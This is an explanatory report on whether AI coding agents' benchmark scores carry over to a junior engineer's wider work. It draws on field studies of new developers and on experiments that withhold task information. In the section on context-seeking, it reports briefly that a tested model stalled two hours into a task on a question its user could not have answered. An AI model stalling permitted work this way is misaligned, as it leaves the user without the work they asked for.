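# Whether coding benchmark skill carries over to the wider work of a junior engineer

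## What coding benchmarks score, and what transfer would mean

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to read files, edit code and run commands, and uses the results to choose its next step. The companies that build these models publish their scores on coding benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks that are marked automatically. Scores have risen fast. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez et al., 2023) introduced the best-known of these benchmarks, and the strongest model tested, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of its problems. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was solving 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, a later, similar benchmark, according to The Decoder.

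Junior software engineers do tasks like these, but they also get incomplete requests and have to find the missing facts or ask for them. They work on code that colleagues are changing at the same time, and they need a reviewer's approval before their changes go live. Whether skill at benchmark tasks carries over to this wider work is an open question. The answer matters beyond software teams because some forecasts of when AI will automate engineering jobs start from benchmark trends.

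### One benchmark item from start to finish

SWE-bench is built from material on GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code. Someone who finds a bug in a project writes an issue, a short public description of the problem. Somebody then submits a proposed change to the code, called a pull request, and a maintainer (a person responsible for the codebase) decides whether to merge it. Jimenez and colleagues collected 2,294 problems from these issues and their pull requests across 12 popular Python projects. A later subset, SWE-bench Verified, keeps 500 of them. According to SWE-bench's site, human annotators reviewed each of the 500 to make sure that the description was clear, the tests were correct, and the task could be solved with the information given.

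Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe what one item contains. The agent gets the text of the issue and the repository, which is all of the project's code, as it stood before the fix. It does not get the human-written fix or the tests that came with it. The agent must produce a patch, a set of edits to the code. A script then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests failed because of the bug and should now pass. The "pass-to-pass" tests passed before and should still pass. The item counts as solved if every test in both groups passes, and there is no partial credit.

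Most items are small. Brand and Denain examine one from the mathematics library sympy that needed changes to five lines, and its issue text already suggested a possible solution. The annotators estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the codebase would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the items and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. They estimated that only three of the 500 would take more than four hours.

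An invented example shows the whole procedure. An online shop has a program that produces a monthly file for its finance department, listing money received and money paid back. The program drops some refunds. As a benchmark item, the issue might read:

> The monthly finance export leaves out a refund if the original payment was made in an earlier month. To reproduce: record a payment on 30 March, refund it on 2 April, run the April export. Expected: one row of type "refund", dated 2 April, with a negative amount. Actual: no such row.

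The agent searches the repository for the export code and finds a query that selects refunds by payment date instead of refund date. It corrects the query, runs the existing tests and submits. A hidden test then sets up the March payment and the April refund and checks that the row appears. Older tests check that ordinary payments still appear exactly once and that the totals add up. All the tests pass, so the agent scores a point.

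The agent needed skill to find one faulty query in a large body of unfamiliar code and repair it without breaking anything nearby. Brand and Denain consider this much more realistic than earlier benchmarks, which gave models self-contained puzzles to solve from scratch.

### The same bug on a new hire's desk

Suppose instead that an engineer in their second week at the shop receives the bug report as the finance department would probably write it: "Some refunds are missing from the April export. Could you fix it before we close the month on Thursday?"

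The new hire first has to learn what counts as a refund. The shop returns money to customers through full and partial card refunds, store credit, and chargebacks, where the customer's bank reverses a payment. The code stores these in different places, and the finance team wants only some of them in this file. The rule for which ones to include is in a spreadsheet that the finance team keeps, not in the repository, and one accountant knows the exceptions.

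The junior engineer also has to find out who owns the service that supplies the refund data, because the engineer named at the top of the file left last year. A colleague has half rewritten the same query in an unmerged branch. A reviewer has to accept the patch, and that reviewer knows that the accounting software reads the file by column position, so an extra column would break the import. If the fix counts some refunds twice, the accounts will be wrong when the export runs on Thursday, and somebody will have to explain why.

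Both versions may require the same code edit, but the benchmark item removes nearly everything around it. The agent works alone on a frozen copy, so it has nobody to ask and nobody else's edits to avoid. It has little missing information to find, because the annotators threw out the unclear issues. Brand and Denain point out that this filtering also removed issues that lacked a clear scope but that an engineer might have solved with more context, and these most resemble the note from finance. Tests replace the reviewer, and the attempt ends once they have run, so a patch that would corrupt next month's accounts doesn't lower the agent's score unless a test catches it. The agent also normally carries nothing forward from one item to the next, whereas the new hire now knows what finance means by a refund.

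Benchmark designers leave people out deliberately, so that a laboratory can run the same 500 items on every new model and compare the results. A real accountant would answer the same question slightly differently each time and would not keep answering it for every new model.

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) observe in *SWE-INTERACT* that designers have mostly made newer benchmarks harder by extending tasks to hours or days of autonomous work, while still supplying complete requirements at the start. In three recent benchmarks they draw on (SWE-bench Pro, DeepSWE and the refactoring part of SWE Atlas), the instructions even specify the interface of the finished code. In real sessions with coding agents, by contrast, developers often start with a short, vague instruction and correct or extend it when they see what the agent has done.

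### Underspecification, context-seeking and collaboration

The note from finance calls on three abilities that are easy to run together.

A task is underspecified if its description omits, is vague about, or contradicts something a person needs to do it correctly. Otherwise, it is well-specified. The finance note is vague about what "refunds" means and gives no example of a missing one. The request would also contradict itself if the accountant had attached a list of missing items that included a chargeback, while the department's written rule excluded chargebacks. The relevant ability is noticing such gaps, which is hard because an underspecified request can look complete to someone who doesn't know what a chargeback is.

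Context-seeking means finding the missing information by searching code, documents and records or by asking people. The new hire might compare the April file with the bank statement, find the finance team's spreadsheet, or ask the accountant.

Collaboration means working with others towards a shared result, which includes sharing plans and keeping commitments. The colleague's half-finished rewrite would be a problem even if the note from finance had included every detail. Somebody has to say "I need to change this query by Thursday. Can yours wait?" and then finish by Thursday.

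An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. It might recognise that "refunds" is ambiguous and then guess what it means. It might find the colleague's unmerged rewrite, which is good context-seeking, but edit the query anyway, which is bad collaboration. Ordinary benchmark items test some context-seeking, since the agent must search the code to find the fault, but they seldom require it to find out what the person wants.

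Asking many questions is not proof of context-seeking either. OpenAI claims on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model fills routine gaps from context and asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, quotes a less favorable report from Theo Browne, who tested the successor model before release. Browne had asked for a new level for a video game. Two hours in, the work was "blocked" on a question about which of two file names an internal reviewing process used, which Browne could not have known. This is one anecdote about one model, so it is little evidence of how often this happens, but it helps define a useful question. The person asked might know the answer, and the agent could not have looked it up. On the finance ticket, "do you count chargebacks?" meets both conditions.

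### Where the scores stood in late 2026

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, released with the model in November 2026, gives results for four leading models on two current coding benchmarks. FrontierCode 2.0 is stricter than most because it scores whether a patch is good enough to merge into a real open-source repository (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*).

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierSWE v2 |
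|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 62.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | 61.2% |

Fable 5.2's predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 32.4% and 56.3% on the same two tests, so these figures will probably be surpassed soon. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, but Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports no improvement over GPT-6 Astra on its own index of coding-agent performance.

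Several older benchmarks are nearly saturated, meaning that the leading models already solve most of the solvable tasks and further progress hardly shows in the scores. Snorkel AI says this of many established coding benchmarks. It has an interest in the claim because it maintains a harder benchmark, but the launch pages are consistent with it. Neither Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 nor OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra includes SWE-bench Verified. On DeepSWE v1.1, the six models in OpenAI's table all score between 67.4% and 74.1%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose tasks take place in a command-line terminal, the same six still range from 19.1% to 57.9%.

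Each of these scores depends on the setup as well as the model. The scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, can make a large difference. Brand and Denain got 33% from DeepSeek R1-0528 on SWE-bench Verified, while the model's maker reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. In February 2026 the research group Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, environments and length limits in its own version of the test, and scores improved significantly as a result, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Spending more does not always raise the score. Franzen notes that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $44.70 per FrontierCode task at its maximum effort setting and scored lower than at the next setting down, which was cheaper.

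OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode with an added instruction to follow the repository's conventions, reuse existing utilities, and avoid unrelated cleanup and excessive test files. OpenAI says the wording resembles what the model receives in Codex, its coding product, and was not tuned for the test. Including the instruction seems reasonable, but it means the model started with roughly the advice that a new hire learns from their first few rejected pull requests.

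### Construct validity

Psychologists call a test's ability to measure what people take it to measure its construct validity, which depends as much on how people interpret the score as on the test itself. Brand and Denain conclude that saturation of SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python repositories on their own. The score is much weaker evidence of how close a model has come to doing a junior engineer's job, because most of what happened to the finance ticket has no counterpart in the test.

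A high SWE-bench score may partly reflect familiarity with the code being tested. The benchmark draws on 12 well-known public projects. The web framework Django accounts for nearly half of the Verified items, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Current models have very likely seen this code in training, and perhaps the fixes too. They would not have the same familiarity with the private code a new hire works on.

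Companies tend to encourage readers to take benchmark scores as evidence of broader engineering ability. Anthropic, for example, publishes Fable 5.2's scores on the same page where it describes the model as able to take on large, loosely defined problems across several repositories. That description may be accurate, but even very high scores on well-specified tasks would not establish it.

Still, a narrow test can be a good predictor of wider skill. A vocabulary test involves no essay writing, but people with large vocabularies may write better essays. Similarly, reading unfamiliar code quickly surely helps an engineer notice that the shop stores three kinds of refund. Listing what a benchmark leaves out therefore can't settle whether coding skill carries over. Someone has to measure the wider work and check whether benchmark scores predict it.

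### Rank, level and trend

Benchmark results could predict how well models do a junior engineer's wider work in three senses, which are often confused. Rank transfer means that models that do better on benchmarks also do better at the wider work. Level transfer means that models reach a similar standard in both. Trend transfer means that models improve equally fast in both.

The numbers in the following table are invented. They show the percentage of tasks that three successive models complete on a benchmark and, under two assumptions, in a junior engineer's wider work.

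| | 2024 model | 2025 model | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Wider work, if only rank transfers | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Wider work, if rank and trend transfer | 10% | 30% | 50% |

In both of the lower rows, the newer model is always better, so the benchmark ranks the models correctly, but it badly overstates what they can do at work. If only the ranking transfers, scores on the wider work rise by 5 points a year while benchmark scores rise by 20. If the trend transfers too, both rise by 20 points a year and the gap between them stays at 30 points.

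A model's level of skill can also transfer when its rank among models does not. Suppose three models score 78%, 80% and 82% on the benchmark, and 81%, 80% and 77% at the wider work. Each model's two scores are within five points of each other, but the order is reversed, so a firm that buys the top scorer on the benchmark gets the worst of the three at the wider work.

Real scores diverge in much the same way, even between benchmarks. In Anthropic's table, Opus 5.5 scores higher than GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode but lower on FrontierSWE. In OpenAI's table, Gemini 3.8 Flash is within 0.3 points of GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE but almost 39 points behind it on Terminal-Bench. Lee finds in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's index of general capability but trails it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering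 part. A new model can also improve on one index and decline on another. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, gained 2 points over its predecessor on a general index but lost 3 on the coding one, mainly because its answers to questions about code more often left out key facts.

Most of these comparisons are between models with similar scores, and bigger differences seem to carry over better. Fable 5.2 outscores Fable 5.1 on every row of Anthropic's table that has figures for both, including office work and web search as well as coding. Rank transfer is unlikely to fail entirely between a weak model and a much stronger one, but there is no similar reason to presume that level or trend transfers.

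They are also harder to measure. A score of 50% on hard tasks may reflect more ability than 80% on easy ones, so comparing a benchmark percentage with a workplace percentage reveals little. One remedy is to give an agent the same task twice, once with all the information and once with some withheld, and to mark both attempts with the same tests. The result on the complete version is the agent's full-information score, and the drop from that score on the incomplete version measures the effect of the missing information. Measuring trends also requires a common scale. Some researchers use the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that they predict a model has a 50% chance of completing.

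Which kind of transfer matters depends on the decision. A firm choosing between two agents needs only rank to transfer. A manager deciding whether to hand over the finance ticket needs the level to transfer, and anyone forecasting when agents will do the whole job needs the trend to transfer. With the invented figures extended in a straight line, agents would reach 80% on the wider work a year and a half after they reached it on the benchmark if the trend transferred, and 12 years after if only rank did.

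## Field studies of what new engineers do at work

Judging how close an agent comes to a junior engineer requires knowing how well junior engineers do the job. Researchers have watched developers at work, interviewed them and their managers, and analysed records of their code changes. Most of this research took place at one company, Microsoft, and nearly all of it predates coding agents.

### Eight graduates in their first job

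In *Novice Software Developers, All Over Again*, Begel and Simon (2008) shadowed new Microsoft developers for two months, all of them within their first six months at the company. Their companion paper, *Struggles of New College Graduates in their First Software Development Job*, reports 85 hours of observation of eight recent graduates, or about eleven hours per person. Four had bachelor's degrees, one had a master's and three had doctorates, according to details quoted in *Expect Less, Get More?* (Brooker, 2012), a software engineer's blog post about the research.

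Writing code was only part of the new graduates' work. A blogger's notes on a talk by Begel, *The Struggles of New Graduates* (2008), also list testing, documentation, specifications, tools and many communication activities, from asking questions to finding the right person. When programming, the graduates read far more than they wrote. When working on bugs, they did much more reproducing, reporting and triaging (deciding which bugs deserve attention) than debugging. A SWE-bench item begins after most of that earlier work is done, because someone has already described the bug and a maintainer has accepted a fix.

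Begel and Simon later described the graduates' strengths and weaknesses in a chapter of Oram and Wilson's *Making Software* (2010). University had prepared them very well for programming, design and debugging. When a program failed, they came up with many hypotheses and tried them all before considering giving up. Their weaknesses were communication, cognition and "orientation", or finding one's way around a large codebase and an existing team. According to the notes on Begel's talk, they were also bad at reproducing bugs and at recognising when they were stuck.

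These graduates could code well and still struggle with the rest of the job, so even in people, coding skill doesn't guarantee the wider skills. The two may still be related, but with only eight participants and no common coding test, the study can't show whether the best programmers also communicated best.

### What developers need to find out, and who knows it

Ko, DeLine and Venolia (2007), in *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams*, watched 17 Microsoft developers for about 90 minutes each. They recorded each time a developer looked for information, where they looked, and whether they found it, and sorted the searches into 21 types of question. The developers varied in experience, so the study is better evidence of what the job requires than of how novices cope.

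Developers got information from colleagues more often than from any other source. *The Next IDE* (Venolia, 2010), a set of slides that includes the study's figures, counts 302 uses of a source. Coworkers accounted for 83 of these, followed by software tools with 42 and documents and the code itself with 22 each. Developers turned to a colleague 13 times out of 14 when they wanted to know the implications of a change, and 12 times out of 16 when they wondered whether a problem was worth fixing. They relied on colleagues much less for questions about how pieces of code connect, which they could easily answer with their tools.

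Many searches failed. The table shows the seven questions that most often went unanswered, because the developer either put off the search or gave up.

| Question | Unsuccessful searches | Longest search |
|---|---|---|
| Which code put the program into this state? | 61% | 21 min |
| Why did someone write the code like this? | 44% | 21 min |
| When does this failure happen? | 41% | 49 min |
| Which code might be behind this behavior? | 36% | 17 min |
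| What has changed in the things I rely on? | 24% | 9 min |
| What should the program do? | 15% | 21 min |
| What are my colleagues working on? | 14% | 11 min |

A better programmer would get some of these answers much faster. The evidence for what caused a program state is mostly in the code and the running program, and benchmark tasks exercise that kind of diagnosis. When developers wanted to know why somebody had written the code a certain way, they sometimes found hints in the change history or old bug reports, but Ko and colleagues conclude that in most cases design knowledge existed only in coworkers' minds. Fifteen of the 17 developers put off a decision because they lacked this knowledge.

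Developers had a fairly low failure rate when they tried to find out what the program was supposed to do, which is also the question in the finance ticket. That may be because the person who knew was often nearby. One developer found out whether "B" was a legal letter in a license key by yelling across the hall. When the colleague who knew was away, developers sent an email and the task stalled.

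The percentages are rough. Many of the teams were in a bug-fixing phase, which probably made questions about failures more common than usual. The study also missed some conversations because several visitors looked into an office, saw the researcher and left.

Ko and colleagues also cite earlier research by Perry, Staudenmayer and Votta, who found that developers spent over half of their time interacting with coworkers. That would leave less than half for coding, reading, testing and everything else a developer does alone. The research dates from 1994 and covers developers in general, so it is at best a rough guide to a junior engineer's week.

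Relying on colleagues' memories is especially hard on newcomers. *Software Development at Microsoft Observed*, a report on a survey of the company's developers, found that 66% had trouble understanding the rationale behind a piece of code and 61% had trouble tracking changes to other code that affected their own. Developers kept detailed models of the code in their heads, relied little on written ones, and needed frequent face-to-face meetings to keep their understanding consistent. As a result, new team members took much longer to become productive.

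### Asking too late

Newcomers should ask early and often when so much knowledge is in other people's heads, but the graduates in Begel and Simon's study waited too long to seek help and tried to cover up gaps in what they thought they should know. All of them felt the first misconception on Begel and Simon's list, in the passage that Brooker quotes: "I must do everything myself so that I look good to my manager." Brooker had felt the same pressure when starting in industry after a PhD, even though feedback from the new employer was almost uniformly positive.

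Begel and Simon's chapter in Oram and Wilson describes a new developer, whom they call Vadim, who couldn't reproduce a bug and went to a more experienced teammate. They read the bug report together, and the teammate saw that it was ambiguous. They looked up who had written it and composed an email asking what it meant. The teammate then found that the author was in the building and suggested that Vadim go and see them in person. Vadim hadn't realised that his task was underspecified, and he needed his teammate to point this out and show him how to get the missing information.

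Later studies found the same reluctance to ask questions. For *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams* (2021), Ju, Sajnani and colleagues interviewed 32 developers who had recently joined a team at Microsoft, 21 of them new to the company, and 15 managers who had recently taken on a developer. Some newcomers hesitated to ask because they felt unsafe or did not want to bother anyone. Of 18 developers who had a mentor or an "onboarding buddy", 14 found them useful, partly because newcomers could ask a mentor "dumb" questions.

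Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues, in *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, surveyed Microsoft developers with 6 to 13 months at the company and received 411 complete replies. In most of the seven product groups that responded, developers said that proactively asking questions and having a mentor helped them become productive sooner. These are the developers' own opinions of what helped, and two of the groups answered differently.

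For *From Correctness to Collaboration*, Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 experienced engineers at a large technology company, most of whom had supervised junior developers several times. The engineers said that juniors need to overcome a reluctance to seek help, and one warned against working "in a hole for three days". They also said that juniors, in their haste, often stick too rigidly to the problem on the ticket and miss the bigger picture, and that AI agents do the same.

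It is therefore fairer to compare an agent with an actual new hire than with an ideal colleague. An ideal colleague who read "some refunds are missing" would realise that the company has several kinds of refund and ask the accountant which ones she meant. A real graduate in their second week might well fix the obvious kind and not mention the others until later. An agent that also guesses has not done what the finance department needs, but it may have done no worse than the junior.

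These studies don't allow a numerical comparison between graduates and agents. Begel and Simon's work is qualitative and doesn't measure what percentage of ambiguous requests a typical graduate would catch. Graduates and agents may also fail for different reasons. A patient mentor can get a novice to talk about a gap they have noticed but hidden, but this doesn't help with an agent that never detected that anything was missing.

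### The first six months

Managers plan for newcomers to take on harder work as they improve. One manager told Ju and colleagues that new developers spend their first week on simple bugs or configuration settings, to learn how the team works. They then spend two or three weeks on small bugs or simple features. Over the next three to nine months they become experts in one area, and eventually they can design a new feature. Another manager expected a newcomer to design something "in a thoughtful way" after three or four months and to work independently after six.

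Early tasks under this approach are simple and well-defined. In a survey accompanying the interviews, 86.1% of managers said they onboarded junior developers this way, compared with 48.6% for senior developers. Only 5.5% gave juniors loosely defined, exploratory tasks, compared with 27.6% for seniors. Only 37 of the 754 managers surveyed replied, so 5.5% is about two people, but the interviews showed the same pattern.

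Managers choose clearly described tasks for new hires, roughly as annotators did for SWE-bench Verified. However, the tasks are much longer. Teams at Microsoft typically scope a task to between one and four weeks, whereas most SWE-bench Verified items would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Managers also come to expect more than this from new hires. Being able to handle only well-specified tasks would seem normal in an engineer's first month, but would worry their manager by the sixth.

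Some juniors don't start with easy tasks, and they often struggle. Twelve of the developers Ju and colleagues interviewed began with whatever was at the top of the team's list, and eight of them called their tasks challenging. One said she had no confidence about an urgent task and wondered why her manager had given it to her. A junior developer with an open-ended technical investigation had delivered nothing by the time of the interview and felt under pressure. Pairing newcomers with an experienced developer made hard early tasks more manageable.

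Other people sometimes cause a newcomer's delays. One developer building a feature with other teams could not get them to review pull requests.

Rastogi and colleagues used records from eight product groups, with several thousand developers in total, to measure how long new hires took to make their first change to the main version of the code and how long they took to match the median existing employee. Newcomers caught up first in the number of changes they submitted, then in lines changed, and last in the number of files they touched. The researchers masked the actual durations for confidentiality, but on a scale where the longest catch-up time is 100, the typical newcomer matched colleagues on number of changes at between 32 and 45, depending on the group, and on files at between 68 and 100. They suggest that files come last because changing many of them takes a broad understanding of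 the system.

Rastogi and colleagues found little or no correlation between how soon new hires made their first change and how long they then needed to reach normal output. Experienced recruits took about 20% longer than entry-level developers to make a first change, comparing medians, perhaps because managers gave the entry-level developers easier first tasks. All of these measures count only code, but the new hires pointed out that they also spent time on meetings, planning, code review and asking questions.

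### What experienced engineers value

Li, Ko and Zhu (2015), in *What Makes A Great Software Engineer?*, asked experienced Microsoft engineers to think of a great engineer they had worked with and say what made that person great. They contacted a random sample of 152 people, balanced across product areas and seniority, interviewed 59 of them in 13 divisions, and identified 53 attributes from their answers. One of these, self-reliance, is close to what Begel and Simon's graduates were aiming for. To the experienced engineers, though, self-reliance meant getting past obstacles without always going to the manager, and asking an expert for help was one way to do that.

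In *What distinguishes great software engineers?*, Li, Ko and Begel (2019) surveyed 1,926 experienced Microsoft engineers to find out which attributes matter most. For each attribute, they asked whether a developer who lacked it could still be great. The top five were writing good code, weighing future value and costs, making informed decisions, not making other people's jobs harder, and learning continuously. Coding benchmarks therefore aim at a skill that experienced engineers consider essential. However, the surveys record opinions about the best engineers, a much higher standard than anyone applies to a new graduate, and the engineers interviewed in 2015 believed that nobody starts out great.

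The engineers interviewed by Dong and colleagues also expected juniors to learn but did not expect this of agents, which was the clearest difference in what they expected of the two. They wanted juniors to ask questions, pick up the team's unwritten habits and act on reviewers' comments. They expected juniors to outgrow reading tickets narrowly, but saw the same behavior in agents as a technical limitation.

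The 15 engineers all worked at one firm and frequently used agents, so their interviews are limited evidence of what employers want from juniors now that agents write code. The older studies can't make up for that limit. Managers at Microsoft used small, clear bugs to teach new developers the codebase and how the team worked. If teams now give such bugs to agents, new engineers may get vague requests sooner and with less practice.

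## Experiments that remove information from the task

Field studies show that new engineers have to notice what a request leaves out, but they can't show whether coding agents do. To test this, several research groups have taken benchmark tasks that an agent can solve, removed essential information from the descriptions, and given the agent a way to ask for it. They then compared the result with the agent's score on the full descriptions.

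The best designs add a third version, in which information is missing and the agent can't ask for it. Suppose an agent solves 80% of tasks with complete descriptions, 20% when details are missing and it can't ask about them, and 50% when it can. Removing the details lowers its score by 60 points, and being able to ask recovers 30 of those, or half.

Questions about the missing information are almost always answered by a simulated user, a language model that has the complete description and plays the person who wants the software. Simulated users are cheap and fairly consistent. They also reply at once, however many questions they get, whereas the developers Ko and colleagues observed at Microsoft sent an email and waited when the colleague who knew the answer was away.

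### Making SWE-bench issues vague

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an early experiment of this kind, used the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a summary that kept the technical terms but dropped much of the detail, and a simulated user had access to the original. By default, agents almost never asked the user questions, so the researchers required them to ask, to test whether the answers would help.

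Every model solved significantly more issues with answers to its questions than without, though still significantly fewer than with the full issue. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of their full-information scores. Claude Sonnet 4, a later and much stronger coder, reached only 61% of its own. It solved 41.8% of the vague issues after asking questions, barely more than Sonnet 3.5's 39.6%, so it lost most of the lead it had on complete descriptions.

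A second experiment made asking questions optional and mixed vague issues with complete ones. A good agent would ask only about the vague ones. The instructions ranged from a neutral note that the agent could ask if anything was unclear to a strong statement that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Vague issues where it failed to ask, neutral instructions | The same, strong encouragement | Complete issues where it asked anyway, strong encouragement |
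|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Encouragement to ask questions made Sonnet 4 better at judging when to ask, but it made Llama ask about nearly everything and DeepSeek ask less. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it performs about as well as Sonnet 4 on ordinary SWE-bench. Two agents with similar coding scores can therefore behave very differently when the task is vague. The study counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that read the code for a while before asking would be counted as never asking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues defend the cutoff by saying that models that don't ask early rarely ask later.

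A bigger problem is that when Qwen 3 Coder was given vague descriptions of famous bugs, it sometimes filled in the missing details correctly using information about the projects from its training data. Guessing correctly scores as well as asking for the details, but it wouldn't work on a company's private code.

### HiL-Bench

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) designed *HiL-Bench* to make guessing useless. The benchmark has 300 tasks. Half are software changes adapted from SWE-bench Pro, and half require a database query that answers a plain-English question. Human annotators planted three to five "blockers" in each task, 1,131 in all, and stored the answers where only a simulated human could see them.

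Missing information accounts for 42% of the blockers. One query has to count "quick pit stops", but neither the database nor its documentation defines "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for countries in the Middle East, which has no agreed boundary. The other 22% are contradictions. In one specification, one line favors keeping the attribution data in referral links and another favors removing it, with no rule for which takes precedence.

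The annotators rejected any blocker that an experienced developer could guess, such as a missing port number when the answer is 8080. They also required that reference models pass a task no more than 5% of the time when they couldn't ask questions, and that at least one model pass close to 90% of the time when it had all the answers.

The agent finds most of the gaps only after it starts working. The refund ticket is similar, since "some refunds are missing" looks clear until the engineer opens the code and finds several kinds of refund. Trinh and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions and a way to ask for clarification, but no access to the database. It asked about 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it had access.

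Agents ask questions through a tool called ask_human. A language model compares each question with the stored blockers and returns the answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise, it replies "irrelevant question". The agent gets three attempts at each task and passes if at least one succeeds.

| Model | Software, full information | Software, must decide to ask | Database, full information | Database, must decide to ask |
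|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 90.7% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 88.7% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 86.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 86.0% | 17.3% |

Models that passed 67% to 85% of the software tasks with full information passed 1% to 9% when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask for the missing information, so their level of skill did not transfer. Their ranking transferred slightly better. Gemini had a clear lead on complete software tasks and came second on incomplete ones. On the database tasks the order was the same in both conditions, but models within 5 points of each other with full information were up to 34 points apart without it. This is a weak test of whether rank transfers, because Trinh and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that top models could solve, which removes most of the differences in coding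 skill.

### Ask-F1 and the arithmetic of several gaps

An agent could find every blocker by asking about everything, and nobody would want to work with it. Trinh and colleagues therefore score the questions too. Recall is the share of blockers that the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that hit a blocker. Ask-F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

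If an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five blockers, and four of the questions each resolve a different blocker, its recall is 80% (4 out of 5) and its precision is 8% (4 out of 50). Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%, which seems too high for an agent that asked 50 questions about one task.

Ask-F1 and the pass rate can rank models differently. On software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models, at 29.9%, because only about a quarter of its questions addressed a blocker, yet it passed the most tasks. Irrelevant questions make an agent tiresome to work with but don't break the code. GPT-5.3-Codex asked too few questions. More than half were relevant, but it asked only 1.5 per software task, while the average task had 3.55 blockers and each question could resolve at most one. It was therefore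 bound to fail most tasks however well it coded.

The very low pass rates should also be read with care, because an agent fails if it misses even one blocker. Suppose a task has four blockers and an agent has the same independent chance of asking about each. If that chance is 27%, which was GPT-5.4's recall on software tasks, the agent finds all four in about 0.5% of attempts. Given three attempts per task, it finds all four at least once in about 1.6% of tasks. If the chance is 55%, those figures rise to 9% of attempts and 25% of tasks. The calculation ignores coding mistakes and is rough in other ways, but it comes close to the result for a newer model. On Trinh and colleagues' full leaderboard, GPT-5.5 had a recall of 55% and passed 32% of the software tasks, up from GPT-5.4's 1%.

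Recall, the share of gaps noticed, doubled from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, while the pass rate rose more than twentyfold, from about 1% to about a third. Recall is the better figure to follow because the pass rates, though correct, exaggerate both how poorly GPT-5.4 asked for missing information and how much GPT-5.5 improved at it. Not every company's models improved in the same way. Claude Opus 4.7's recall on software tasks was 35%, the same as its predecessor's, although its pass rate rose from 9% to 15%.

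### SWE-Clar

Results from October 2026 look much better. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from real jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request for new software and can question a simulated client for an unlimited number of rounds. A second model checks each of the client's replies before the agent sees it. Once the agent decides it has enough information, it builds the software without further contact with the client.

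Li and colleagues then run two copies of the agent from the same starting point. One writes the software, and the implementation score is the share of tasks on which that software passes every acceptance test. The other answers about five questions per task on what the client wants, and the clarification score measures the quality of its answers. The copies never see each other's work, so the questions can't reveal a requirement to the copy that writes the code.

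GPT-6 Astra had the highest implementation score, 67%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 60%. GLM-5.3 Flash scored lowest of the nine models, at 39%. With only 100 tasks, the order of the top few could easily change in another sample. GPT-6 Astra was also used to create the benchmark. It extracted the requirements from the original conversations between clients and freelancers and helped write the acceptance tests, which two human reviewers then cross-checked.

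Across the nine models, the clarification and implementation scores had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Both scores depend on the same conversation with the client, so a model that asks good questions will do better on both. The correlation shows that understanding what the client wants goes along with delivering it, but it doesn't show that good coders are good at asking questions, or that a high score on a benchmark with complete descriptions predicts either score.

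For two of the cheaper models, Li and colleagues also ran the tasks with no client and with the complete requirements.

| Model | No client | Asks the client first | Complete requirements | Share of gap closed by asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% | 52% |

Luna scored 69 points higher with complete requirements than without them, and asking questions recovered 43 of those points, or 62%. It still lost 26 points because it didn't learn everything it needed, and it lost another 25 even with complete requirements. Imperfect asking and imperfect coding therefore lowered its score by about the same amount, so improving only its coding would leave about half the failures in place.

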